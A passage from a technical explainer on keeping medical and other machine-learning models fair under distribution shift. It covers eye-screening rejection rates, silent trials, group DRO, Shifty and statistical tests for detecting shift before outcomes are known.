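4. Compare the gap between the groups with a limit set in advance, say 5 points, and repeat the comparison on real afternoon photographs, because artificial darkening may leave out effects such as blur.

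Assume that everyone with a positive result sees a specialist, but that only 60% of people with a rejected image come back for another appointment. Among patients who have the disease, the results might be:

| | 60 or under | Over 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Images rejected, originals | 10% | 20% |
| Images rejected, darkened copies | 20% | 40% |
| Cases caught among accepted images, both versions | 95% | 95% |
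| Patients who reach a specialist, originals | 91.5% | 88% |
| Patients who reach a specialist, darkened copies | 88% | 81% |

An audit restricted to accepted images would find no gap in either version. Yet the gap in who reaches a specialist doubles from 3.5 points to 7, which is over the limit. Write r for the share of images rejected, s for the share of cases caught among accepted images, and h for the share of rejected patients who come back. The share who reach a specialist is (1 − r) × s + r × h. If s and h are the same in both groups, then

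gap = (r for over-60s − r for younger patients) × (s − h)

With the darkened copies, the gap is 0.20 × (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.07, or 7 points. The designer can therefore narrow it by making rejection rates more equal, perhaps with blinds or eye drops, or by helping rejected patients reach a specialist. If having specialists review rejected images remotely, as in Thailand, raised h to 0.80, the gap would fall to 3 points, though older patients would still wait longer for an answer.

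### A test set for drivers

Test sets can cover several anticipated conditions at once. In November 2026, *Who does drowsiness detection protect?*, from the European-funded ethical AI project ALFIE, described an audit of six models that check images of drivers' faces for signs of fatigue. The EU has required drowsiness warnings in new vehicles since July 2024. Many warning systems monitor steering instead of using a camera, but cameras are becoming more common.

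The audit team assembled about 2,000 images of drivers, half of them drowsy, from three public datasets. Five annotators labelled each driver's perceived ethnicity and gender, along with any glasses or facial hair. The team ran each model on the full camera frame and on the face alone, which gave 12 configurations. It compared groups by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of drowsy drivers detected with the share of alarms that are correct.

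Performance differed most between ethnic groups, with a gap of 27 to 42 points between the best- and worst-served groups in every configuration. The models did significantly worse on drivers with glasses in nine of the 12 configurations, which a designer could have predicted, since glasses cover the eyes. They also did significantly better on bearded drivers in nine configurations, although a beard should not make tiredness easier to see. ALFIE suggests that the models may have learned a shortcut. One model missed 31% of drowsy women and 15% of drowsy men, a difference that its overall accuracy did not show.

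Five of the six models are public and the sixth is the team's own, so the results may not apply to the systems in production cars. The gaps between ethnic groups may also partly reflect differences between the three datasets, much as pooling data from two hospitals made comparisons of X-ray models by race misleading.

### Documenting the purpose and the data

A designer should record what the interviews reveal in a *statement of intended use*, saying whom the system is for, who will operate it, with what equipment, and where it should not be used. The statement should also define the outcome. Dobson and colleagues found that New Zealand's scale for grading diabetic eye disease does not map directly onto the US and UK standards behind most commercial tools, so the same eye can have a different correct label in New Zealand. A buyer could spot this outcome shift by comparing the tool's definition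 of the outcome with the New Zealand scale.

Documentation of the training data can show who is missing from it. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the STANDING Together recommendations, 29 items that experts and patient representatives agreed on after three rounds of online voting and a meeting. Eighteen of the items cover how the people who compile a dataset should describe its contents and limits, including in a plain-language summary (HTN, *Research study involving 350 experts from 58 countries offers recommendations*, 2025). The rest cover how developers use the data.

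Alderman and colleagues describe several ways in which a group can be missing from a dataset. Its members may struggle to reach health services and so have no records. Compilers may merge small groups into "other", or delete the records of people who don't fit a standard category, such as patients whose gender is neither male nor female. Poorer hospitals may have no money to compile data. A developer who knows of such a gap can look for data on the missing patients or exclude them from the intended use until there is evidence about them.

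Under the recommendations, developers should treat missing information about a dataset as a limitation in itself. The recommendations represent a broad consensus (194 people from 25 countries voted in the first round), but a vote can't show that models built on well-documented data are fairer.

### Silent trials

In a *silent trial*, a model runs on live data at the site where staff will use it, but clinicians don't see its predictions. The trial can therefore reveal unexpected shifts without wrong predictions affecting care. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman et al., 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on held-out data from the original dataset. On 523 kidneys in the silent trial, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance,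 and it classified every kidney as obstructed.

The team suspected three shifts. The new patients were younger (35 weeks on average, down from 61), the balance between left and right kidneys had changed, and the images looked different. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The team then noticed that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUROC to 0.84. After retraining on both sets of data, the model reached an AUROC of 0.92 in a second silent trial on 711 kidneys. The difference in file format had caused most of the failure, and the change in patients, which a fairness review would probably have examined first, had little effect.

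Kwong and colleagues also compared groups in the second trial. A version of the model that added age and side as inputs caught at least 95% of obstructed kidneys in every group that had any, which they took as support for its safety. But only six of those kidneys belonged to girls. The model caught all six, but that result is compatible with a true rate as low as about 54%, so the trial could easily have missed a serious gap between girls and boys.

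Few silent trials examine the surrounding work in detail. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures such as AUROC. Far fewer checked the predictions against what clinicians on site found, and the trials reported relatively little about the people who would use the tools. No formal guidelines exist for such trials, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), but an international project called CANAIRI is developing some.

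A useful protocol for fairness would also count how often the model is missing an input or is used on a kind of patient it was not built for. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) recommends measuring both, along with calibration and subgroup results. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026) adds stress tests on difficult images, such as scans distorted by metal implants.

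### Declining, overriding and reporting

Designers can also prepare for shifts by building systems that decline to predict when an input looks unfamiliar or unreadable. This prevents some errors, but it also has drawbacks, which may affect some groups more than others. *Retinograd-AI* (2025) describes a model that judges the quality of eye images from people with inherited retinal disease. The model accepted 80.2% of images from white patients and 67.7% from Asian and mixed-ethnicity patients. Children under 15 had by far the lowest acceptance rate of any age group, 39.0%, but in India patients over 60 had the lowest rate. Developers therefore have to measure rejections by group in each setting.

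A model can also reject too few images. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) reports that a human grader at a public clinic in India found 50 eyes unreadable, and that cataracts caused or accompanied the problem in 21 of them. The AI rejected only four of the 50 and gave the other 46 a result that the image may not have supported. Brant and colleagues note that each institution could in principle adjust the threshold for rejecting images. As the formula above shows, the right threshold depends partly on what happens to patients whose images are rejected.

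Staff also need a way to override the model. After the Thai study, Google considered training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases. Overrides can correct errors caused by a shift, but they can also add bias if staff trust the model less for some patients than for others. Hospitals can check for this bias by recording each override, its reason and the patient's outcome. They can't check for it in a silent trial, because staff don't see the predictions.

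A channel for reporting failures can reveal problems that no test covered. Tinco Aliaga and colleagues argue that people affected by a model should be able to get an explanation and to appeal, and that a system should record which version produced a result. They cite a review of frameworks for buying and monitoring AI, which found that 84% covered planning, 24% covered continuous improvement and none discussed when to retire a tool. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) found many calls for feedback channels but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire models in practice. Reports will also be incomplete, because a patient mistakenly told that nothing is wrong may not learn of the error for years, and patients who don't speak the clinic's language are less likely to complain. A lack of complaints from a group is therefore weak evidence that the model serves it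 well.

### Remedies from choice of problem to deployment

Schrouff and colleagues, whose fairness correction for intensive care made matters worse in the cardiac units, recommend looking beyond the algorithm. They suggest a remedy at each stage of a project:

- **Choice of problem:** prefer tasks where unfair errors would do less harm, or where clinical or policy safeguards exist.
- **Data collection:** gather early data from places where the model may be used and a shift seems likely, and test which parts of the data differ.
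- **Choice of outcome:** consider an intermediate output for which unfairness would matter less, such as outlining a structure in an image instead of giving a diagnosis.
- **Algorithm:** use a technical method only if the data support its assumptions. Inputs designed by hand may also make a model more robust.
- **Deployment:** first observe the model without acting on its predictions, retrain it for the site if necessary, and keep monitoring fairness after launch.

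Schrouff and colleagues suggest these options but did not test them. User research can inform the first three, which are easiest to change before anyone has trained a model. For example, if the designers of an eye-screening system learn early that patients struggle to travel, they could have the model rank photographs for a remote specialist instead of deciding which patients must travel.

### Does involving users make models fairer?

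Field studies show that observation can uncover serious problems, but there is little evidence on whether involving users reduces later fairness gaps, because most of the literature describes or recommends the process without measuring its effect. *Bias in Medical AI in Relation to Patient Empowerment and Digital Equity*, a scoping review from November 2026, found that authors mostly discussed remedies for bias as recommendations or future directions and seldom implemented and evaluated them. *Co-research in the development of AI and digital health tools* (2026), a review of cancer care, recommends that future participatory studies routinely report ethical and trust-related outcomes and that users stay involved in monitoring and updates. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rambach, Gleim and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that evidence on how developers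 apply such methods is limited.

To test directly whether user research reduces bias, researchers could develop two versions of a model, one with user research and one without, and compare their fairness gaps at the same new sites. Neither the Thai nor the Toronto study did this. It is reasonable to expect user research to help, since developers can't test for a condition nobody has noticed, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

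The people a designer consults may also be unrepresentative. *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI* (2026) is based on interviews with 14 staff members in one intensive-care unit, and the unit's leaders helped choose them. Patients are harder to sample than staff. Someone who can't take a day off for an eye appointment probably can't attend a workshop either, and a researcher who observes a clinic won't meet the people who never get there. The training data often leave out these same people. *An Evidence-Based Framework for Patient-Facing Artificial Intelligence Integration in the Emergency Department* (2026) therefore recommends deliberately including the groups at highest risk of exclusion and working with them throughout the project, instead of asking for feedback once. *Operationalising Inclusion for Participatory Design* (2026) suggests patient partners and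 community advisory boards.

Designers cannot foresee every shift, even if they consult the right people. Nurses and patients in Toronto could not have been expected to warn the developers about file formats. A silent trial can catch only shifts that are already present, so one that ended in 2019 would have missed any caused by COVID-19. Designers can at least list the changes that should prompt a new test, such as a different camera, a software update or a new group of patients, and make sure the staff who would notice them first know whom to tell.

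## Can training protect against shifts not yet seen?

Training can protect a model against a future shift if the developer correctly guesses which parts of the data will stay the same. A hospital that expects a different mix of city and rural patients, but no change within either group, can train its pneumonia model to work for any mix. That training will not help if the rural clinics buy new X-ray machines. The main methods depend on different guesses about what will stay the same, and they need different data.

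| Method | What has to stay the same | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group training | The data within each group | Source data with each person's group |
| Shifty | The data within each group, with group shares inside a stated range | The same, plus the range |
| Hiding the group or site | The link between the outcome and the features that remain | Data from several groups or sites |
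| Causal feature selection | The link between the outcome and the inputs kept | Source data and a causal graph |
| Robust training for covariate shift | P(Y\|X) | Source data and target inputs |
| Distributional stability | The data within each group | Source data with each person's group |

### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises a model's average loss, a score that rises as its predictions get worse. The average can be low even when a small group fares badly. *Group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

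minimise over models f: max over groups g of L_g(f)

Here L_g(f) is the average loss of model f on group g. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, train large neural networks this way:

1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Calculate the loss on some training examples. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × its loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
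3. Update the model, counting each example in proportion to its group's weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Suppose the hospital's patients fall into three groups: city residents, rural residents and seasonal migrants. With η = 1, far larger than a developer would use, the weights might move like this:

| Round | Losses (city, rural, migrant) | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
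| 1 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.80 | 0.25, 0.30, 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 | 0.21, 0.28, 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.21, 0.28, 0.51 |

The weight on migrants increases as long as their loss is the highest. Once the losses are equal, every weight grows by the same factor, so each group's share of the total stays constant.

The overall loss in any future mix of these groups is a weighted average of the three group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. If all three are 0.45, the overall loss stays at 0.45 even if migrants become half of all patients. But if the clinics that treat migrants switch to scanners that were not in the training data, the loss for migrants may double, and training does not limit that increase.

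The protection therefore depends on how the developer defines the groups. If the groups are city and rural, an outbreak in the villages changes the data within the rural group, and the protection no longer holds. Sagawa and colleagues instead make a separate group for each combination of attribute and outcome, such as rural patients with pneumonia. An outbreak then changes only each group's share of the data, provided that P(X|Y,A) stays the same. If the model errs on at most 10% of each group, neither of its equalized odds gaps can exceed 10 percentage points. The gaps may well be that large, though, because the method is designed to lower the highest loss, not to equalize the losses.

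Group DRO can also fail to protect the groups it was trained on. In one experiment, researchers trained models to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men, so the models could use gender as a shortcut. With standard settings, both ordinary training and group DRO produced models that were right about 95% of the time on average but only 41% of the time for the worst group. Both had fitted the training images almost perfectly, so the training loss was close to zero in every group and group DRO had no worst group to prioritise.

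The remedy was to stop the models from memorising the data. With a strong penalty on large parameters, worst-group accuracy was 87% for group DRO and 38% for ordinary training. Stopping the training early gave 88% and 25%. After tuning each method on three tasks, the team found these worst-group accuracies:

| Task (and shortcut) | Ordinary training | Equal weight for every group | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
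| Water bird or land bird | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour (gender) | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Whether two sentences agree or conflict (words such as "never") | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Giving every group equal weight worked nearly as well on the images but hurt performance on the sentences, where the model overemphasised a rare group and did worse on others. For neural networks, there may be no set of fixed weights that minimises the worst-case loss. Sagawa and colleagues construct a small example in which every choice of fixed weights leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0, although a model with a worst-case loss of 0.6 exists.

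Small groups remain a weak point because a model's accuracy tends to fall more between training and testing when a group has few examples. In the bird task, it fell by 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant the developer tunes, compensated for this and raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. However, too large a C harmed the bigger groups. Tuning C also requires enough labelled examples from the worst group to measure its accuracy, and a hospital with a few dozen migrant patients would not have them.

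These 2019 experiments tested the models on new examples from the same groups, so they are evidence only about changes in group shares. In the X-ray comparison described earlier, methods that gave more weight to badly served groups narrowed the gaps between groups in Boston, but fairness there did not reliably predict fairness elsewhere.

A developer who cannot name the groups can train a model to guard against every distribution within some distance of the source data, but this tends to make the model too cautious. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* calculates the distance needed for a group that makes up 20% of the source data. To cover every share from 10% to 90%, the distance must be at least 1.15, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure. That range also includes populations in which the patients and their outcomes have changed drastically,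 and training must account for those too.

### A guarantee over a range of group shares

Group DRO limits a group's loss but does not certify a limit on a fairness gap. Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, present Shifty, an algorithm that certifies such a limit. This can be useful even if only the shares of city and rural patients change, because the gap between men and women can change while the gap between city and rural patients stays the same. Suppose the model flags men more often than women, by 2 percentage points in the city and 12 in the countryside, and that each place has equal numbers of men and women. The overall gap between men and women is 3 points when a tenth of patients are rural and 6 points when four tenths are.

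Shifty works as follows:

1. The user chooses a fairness measure, the largest acceptable gap, a confidence level and a range for each group's share.
2. The algorithm splits the source data in two and trains a candidate model on one part.
3. On the other part, it calculates an upper confidence limit for the gap, using the least favourable group shares in the range.
4. If the limit is within the acceptable gap, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns no model.

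The second part has to be separate because a model can look fair by chance on the data used to build it. The model in the example has a true worst gap of 6 points if the rural share can reach 40%, so Shifty would almost certainly reject it under a 5-point limit. If the range stopped at 20%, the worst gap would be 4 points, and whether the model passed would depend on how many patients the hospital had for the test. After a rejection, the developer can collect more data, narrow the range or accept a larger gap.

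Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on the Adult census data and on records of university entrance exams and later student success. Its models stayed fair under demographic shift where those of existing methods did not. However, *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* shows that Shifty's models can be inaccurate. On Adult, their accuracy was up to 30 points below that of ordinary training. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting which US defendants will reoffend, it stayed close to 50%. At some settings, Shifty returned no model in up to five of ten runs.

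### Hiding the group or the site

Researchers who work on shift often train networks whose features look alike across sites, and fairness researchers do the same across groups. Barrainkua and colleagues note how similar these aims are and warn that solving the two problems separately can give a worse model than solving them together, for instance by learning features that look alike across both sites and groups.

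*Adversarial training*, the approach behind DANN, is a common way to do this. The model minimises

prediction loss − λ × adversary's loss

while the adversary, a second network that tries to guess the group or site from the model's features, minimises its own loss. The two sides take turns, so the model keeps removing whatever the adversary has learned to use. A larger λ hides more and usually costs more accuracy. The developer needs each person's group, or inputs from at least two sites.

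The adversary can only detect differences present in its training data. In the Toronto kidney study, the file format caused most of the failure, and an adversary trained only on the original JPEG images could not have made the model ignore it.

Hiding the site can also remove information the model needs. If the features have the same distribution at two hospitals, the model's average predicted risk must be the same at both. If 14% of patients have pneumonia at one hospital and 20% at the other, that average will be wrong by at least 3 percentage points at one of them.

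In a related approach, feature disentanglement, a network separates out the features linked to the group, and the model predicts from the others. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* describes the results as easy to interpret but notes that the quality of the separation is difficult to measure directly.

### Keeping only stable inputs

With tabular data, a developer can choose which inputs to drop. Singh and colleagues start from a causal graph that includes the shifts the developer expects. They use it to find a set of inputs Z for which P(Y|Z) is the same at every site, then train a model on Z alone with a fairness constraint. In their flu simulation, described earlier, this meant leaving out temperature.

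This method needs no data from the new site, but if the graph omits a shift, the method may keep an unstable input. It is also poorly suited to images, because a single pixel has no stable meaning that a developer could put in a graph.

Sometimes no useful input is stable. Suppose a pneumonia model uses only blood oxygen and X-ray features, and each clinic uses different oxygen meters and scanners. The method then has to drop both inputs, and the remaining model gives all patients the same risk. This model satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds but is useless for deciding whom to treat. Even that single risk is wrong if the disease becomes more common. The hospital could standardise its equipment, record a more stable input such as age, or keep an unstable input and collect data from each clinic to check it.

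*Robust Fairness Under Covariate Shift* (Ashkan Rezaei and colleagues, 2021) keeps all the inputs and assumes that P(Y|X) stays the same. It trains the model against the outcomes that would make its predictions worst while still matching statistics of the source data, and requires the model to be fair on the target inputs. Where target patients resemble few source patients, the source data constrain these worst-case outcomes less, so the predictions become more cautious. The method needs inputs from the target site, but not outcomes, so it suits a hospital that has already chosen where to use its model. It offers no protection if P(Y|X) changes, so that the same chart indicates a different risk.

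### Fairness as stability

In September 2026, *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* proposed defining fairness as resistance to shift. A model is ε-stable if its predictions change by at most ε, on a chosen measure, under every population change the developer wants to cover.

For changes in group shares, this turns out to be a familiar criterion. Write r₀ and r₁ for the rates at which the model flags two groups, and π for the share of group 1. The overall rate is

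Φ(π) = r₀ + π × (r₁ − r₀)

If the model flags 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, the overall rate falls from 80% to 40% as group 1's share of the population, π, rises from 0 to 1. The largest possible change is 40 points, which equals the demographic parity gap (the difference between the two groups' rates), so a model is perfectly stable under this shift only if it flags both groups at the same rate. If the developer instead varies a group's share among people who have the outcome, stability means equal true-positive rates. For small changes to one person's inputs, stability means that similar people get similar predictions.

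The proposal adds a target rate t, because a model can be stable at an undesirable rate. It requires that the average of (Φ(π) − t)², taken over a range of shares, be at most δ. This average is the variance of Φ(π) plus the squared distance between its mean and t, so the condition limits both the drift and the error in the level. Training takes three steps:

1. Choose t and a range of shares, such as 5% to 95%.
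2. Draw 30 shares at random from the range. For each one, reweight the source data to match it and train a simple model.
3. Among all weighted mixtures of these models, find the one with the lowest estimated loss that meets the condition.

In return, the developer gets a guarantee that holds with high probability for every share π in the range:

|Φ(π) − t| ≤ (√δ + sampling error) × (1 + |π − mean share| / standard deviation of shares)

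Shares spread evenly from 5% to 95% have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.26. The paper's state experiment permits a parity gap of 1 point, which corresponds to √δ = 0.0026. Apart from sampling error, the overall rate then stays within 0.7 points of t, even at the ends of the range.

A constant rate isn't always desirable. In the pneumonia example, the disease affects 10% of city patients and 20% of rural ones. If the rural share rises from a tenth to a third, overall prevalence rises from 11% to 13.3%, so the hospital should flag more people. The version for true-positive rates avoids this problem because it keeps the model catching the same share of ill patients.

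### Results on 11 new states

The paper's California income experiment, mentioned earlier, compares several of these approaches. In the 11 test states, white residents made up between 68% and 95% of the population. These are the results for demographic parity:

| Method | Average accuracy | Average parity gap | Largest distance from target rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.1% | 12.2 points | 3.2 points |
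| Parity constraint during training | 76.0% | 7.9 points | 5.5 points |
| Adjusting predictions afterwards | 75.3% | 4.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Mixture trained for the worst case | 75.8% | 4.8 points | 3.6 points |
| Stable mixture | 76.4% | 5.2 points | 1.5 points |
| Shifty | 65.1% | 0.6 points | 40.3 points |

Every correction narrowed the gap, but only Shifty met the limit of 1 point, and it lost 10 points of accuracy. Its tiny gap and huge distance from the target rate suggest that it gave nearly everyone the same prediction. The stable mixture had a slightly larger gap than two of the other methods, but it did better on true-positive rates. Its gap there was 2.2 points, the same as for the mixture trained for the worst case, compared with 3.6 for a constraint during training and 8.1 for ordinary training.

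The last column favours the stable mixture because the other methods weren't designed to reach the target. The team had set the target at the ordinary model's average prediction, so a method scores well mostly by staying close to what an uncorrected model would predict. The states also differ in more than their racial mix, which violates the assumption behind the guarantee and may explain why the mixture's gap was 5.2 points instead of 1.

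The developers ran this test of their own method, with simple models, one training state and five runs. On the Adult data, the stable mixture lost more accuracy than competing methods when the team required a small parity gap. When the team instead required equal true-positive rates on the same data, all the methods in the main comparison, which left out Shifty, had accuracies within half a point of each other.

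### Does enforcing fairness on source data help elsewhere?

A fairness constraint usually lowers accuracy on the source data. It can raise or lower accuracy on the target data, depending on the shift, as Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) show in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* They assume that the error rate within each group stays the same and only the groups' shares change.

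Suppose an ordinary model errs on 10% of city patients and 30% of rural ones, while a model trained to have equal error rates errs on 18% of both. The fair model is better overall if the city's share of target patients is below

(rural error of ordinary model − error of fair model) / (rural error − city error of ordinary model) = (30 − 18) / (30 − 10) = 0.6

When 80% of patients are from the city, the ordinary model errs on 14% of patients and the fair one on 18%. When 40% are, the error rates are 22% and 18%. A developer can use source data to estimate the ordinary model's error rate in each group and the fair model's shared rate, then calculate how far the mix would have to change before the fair model made fewer errors.

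Maity and colleagues also ask when fair training on skewed source data produces the model that would be best for the target. The best target model must be fair, but that is not enough, and they construct a case in which the constraint still does harm. If fairness means equal overall error rates, it is enough that only the groups' shares have changed. If it means equalized odds, it is enough that the outcome is equally common overall in source and target, and that the shift changes only the group makeup of the people with each outcome. An outbreak that raises the total number of pneumonia cases would break this condition, and the constraint might then help or harm.

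Their simulations met the condition by making one group rare in the source data and giving the groups equal shares in the target. The fair model's target accuracy hardly changed as the group became rarer. In the most extreme case, when the group made up 2% of the source data, the ordinary model misclassified everyone in that group who did not have the outcome, and its target accuracy fell to about 75%.

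On COMPAS, the team resampled the test data so that four groups defined by race and sex were equally large. Over 100 random splits, a model trained for equalized odds was right 65.2% of the time on this balanced data, compared with 63.4% for an ordinary model. On test data with the original mix, the ordinary model was more accurate (66.8% to 66.0%). The gain on the balanced data is modest, and the team had built the shift to suit the theory. The Adult data showed the same pattern.

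When the data shifted from California to other states, a less tidy change, models trained with a parity constraint were still slightly more accurate than ordinary ones (76.0% versus 75.1%), though accuracy varied by 0.5 to 0.7 points between runs. By contrast, in the intensive-care study, where the errors within each age group had changed, a correction made in the general units widened the gap in the cardiac units. Maity and colleagues advise developers to check on target data whether enforcing fairness has improved the model's performance.

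## How can a harmful shift be noticed before outcomes are known?

A hospital can detect many shifts within days by comparing new patients' records, and the model's responses to them, with the source data. Most differences it finds will be harmless, so finding one is a reason to check some outcomes. Some harmful shifts don't show up in this comparison, so the model may have become unfair even if the hospital finds no difference.

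Outcomes often arrive late. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) notes that a bank may learn of a fraud only from a later customer complaint, and of a loan default only months after lending. Some outcomes never arrive. A bank can't observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a hospital may not hear that a patient it sent home had pneumonia. Without outcomes, a developer can still compare inputs, the features inside the model, its predictions, and explanations of those predictions between training and deployment. To look for bias, the developer can repeat each comparison within each group, but small groups provide less data and every extra test adds a chance of a false alarm.

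### Three tests for a difference

The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* compares one variable at a time, such as age or the model's risk score. For each value s, the developer calculates the share of old patients at or below s, F_old(s), and the same share of new patients, F_new(s). The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

D = max over s of |F_old(s) − F_new(s)|

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, D, is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 60% of old patients and 45% of new ones score at or below 0.3, and the gap is smaller at every other score, D is 0.15. With 500 patients in each group, a D above about 0.09 is significant at the 5% level. With 100 in each group, the threshold is about 0.19, so the same change would not be significant. A developer who tests 20 unchanged variables at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni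 correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which makes each test less sensitive.

One-variable tests miss changes in combinations. Fever and low oxygen may each be as common as before but now occur together more often. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares whole records, using a similarity score k that is near 1 for almost identical records and near 0 for very different ones:

MMD² = average k(old, old′) + average k(new, new′) − 2 × average k(old, new)

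If nothing has changed, new records resemble old ones as much as old ones resemble each other, so the measured difference is close to zero. To find out how large a difference could arise by chance, the developer shuffles the labels "old" and "new" many times and recalculates the difference each time.

In a *classifier test*, the developer trains a second model to tell old records from new ones, then measures its accuracy on records it has not seen. Take the earlier example in which older patients made up a fifth of the old site's patients and half of the new site's. The developer draws 1,000 records from each site and trains the classifier on half of them. If only the age mix differs, the classifier can do no better than guess "new" for older patients and "old" for younger ones. On the other 1,000 records, it gets these results:

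| | Older (guess: new) | Younger (guess: old) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old site | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| New site | 250 | 250 | 250 |

The classifier is right 650 times out of 1,000. Without a shift, it would be right about 500 times, give or take 16, so the difference is far too large to be chance. If the share of older patients had risen only from 20% to 22%, the classifier's accuracy would be about 51%, which is too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing with only 1,000 records.

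The classifier's accuracy measures how different the data are, not how much harm the difference does. If the hospital started printing a logo in the corner of every X-ray, the classifier would distinguish new X-rays from old ones nearly every time, even if the pneumonia model ignored the logo.

### Detecting shifts in diabetic eye screening

In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) compared versions of these three tests on 130,486 retinal photographs from California. They first trained a model to grade diabetic retinopathy. The model caught 50% to 79% of the cases needing referral, depending on the ethnic group, although the lowest figure came from a group with only 261 test images.

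To simulate a shift, they kept the source data mixed and filled the target data with a single kind of patient or image. They drew repeated samples and counted how often each test raised an alarm, with the false-alarm rate set at 5%. Their MMD test used a similarity score learned by a neural network, and their Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests compared the grading model's predictions.

| Target data | Images the classifier test used from each dataset (training + testing) | Classifier's detection rate | Other tests |
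|---|---|---|---|
| Images too poor to grade | 100 + 50 | 100% | Both detected it |
| Patients with other eye diseases | 500 + 500 | 100% | Both did about as well |
| Lowest acceptable image quality | 500 + 500 | 100% | Less sensitive, especially MMD |
| White patients | 100 + 500 | 100% | MMD did as well |
| Latin American patients (the largest group in the source) | 2,000 + 500 | Nearly 100% | Neither detected it |
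| Women | 30,000 + 500 | 79% | Neither detected it |

The hardest shift to detect, a change in the mix of women and men, would have done little harm, because the model caught 66% of referable cases in both groups. The shift towards patients with other eye diseases was easy to detect and had mixed effects. The model caught more of the referable cases among these patients (82%, against 58% in other patients), but it was less accurate in deciding whom to refer (90% against 94%).

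The simulated shifts were also extreme. Few clinics go from a mixed population to women only. When Koch and colleagues only made low-quality images more common, weaker shifts were harder to detect. They stress that a shift does not necessarily worsen performance, and recommend responding to an alarm by investigating its cause and consequences.

Later work detected changes in the ratio of male to female patients with far fewer images, though it used chest X-rays, where sex is often visible, rather than retinal photographs, where experts cannot see it. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, applied an MMD test to features from networks trained on images without labels. The test detected 85% of these changes with 250 X-rays and all of them with 1,000. Tests on the model's predictions detected fewer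 than 5% of them but were much better at detecting changes in how common a disease was, so a monitor needs both kinds of test.

Roschewitz and colleagues also tried to identify the kind of shift. Their method estimates the new prevalence, resamples the source data to match it, and repeats the tests. If a difference in features remains, the images or patients must have changed too. With 1,000 images, the method correctly identified 95% of prevalence shifts and 85% of shifts in which both prevalence and the patients or equipment changed. It needs no target outcomes, unlike the causal-graph tests described earlier, but it has no category for outcome shift.

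### Comparing the model's reasons

A model can keep making the same predictions for different reasons. To detect this, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, calculate Shapley values, which measure how far each input moved a person's score from the average. They then train a classifier to tell old data from new using these values instead of the inputs themselves. If the classifier cannot do so, the model is using its inputs much as before.

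Their simulations show where this differs from other tests:

- **Two inputs become correlated.** Each input kept its own distribution, and the model relied on their product. With 50,000 records on each side, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the separate inputs found nothing, while the same tests on the explanations found an unmistakable change. A test on both inputs together would also have worked.
- **An input the model does not use changes.** The input test raised an alarm, but the explanations stayed the same. The hospital's new logo would be a case of this kind.
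- **Two inputs swap ranges.** The model added the inputs together, so its predictions had the same distribution as before, but the explanations changed. A pneumonia model might likewise flag as many rural patients as ever, but now mostly because of age instead of fever.

Mougan and colleagues also trained a model on data from California to predict long commutes, then applied it to data from other states and Puerto Rico four years later. The explanations of the model's predictions changed most in Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most to the difference. This would show a developer where to look, but not whether errors had increased.

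A later thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025), compares explanations between social groups instead of between periods. A model meets its criterion of *equal treatment* if a classifier cannot predict a person's group from the explanations. The check needs each person's group but no outcomes. It is stricter than demographic parity, because equal distributions of feature contributions imply equal distributions of scores. Like demographic parity, it therefore penalises accurate models when the groups' outcome rates differ.

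### A harmful shift with no trace in the inputs

Suppose the pneumonia model flags every patient with a high fever and no one else. A virus that causes fever without pneumonia then spreads in the villages, while a form of pneumonia without fever becomes more common there. Of 1,000 rural patients, as many have a fever as before:

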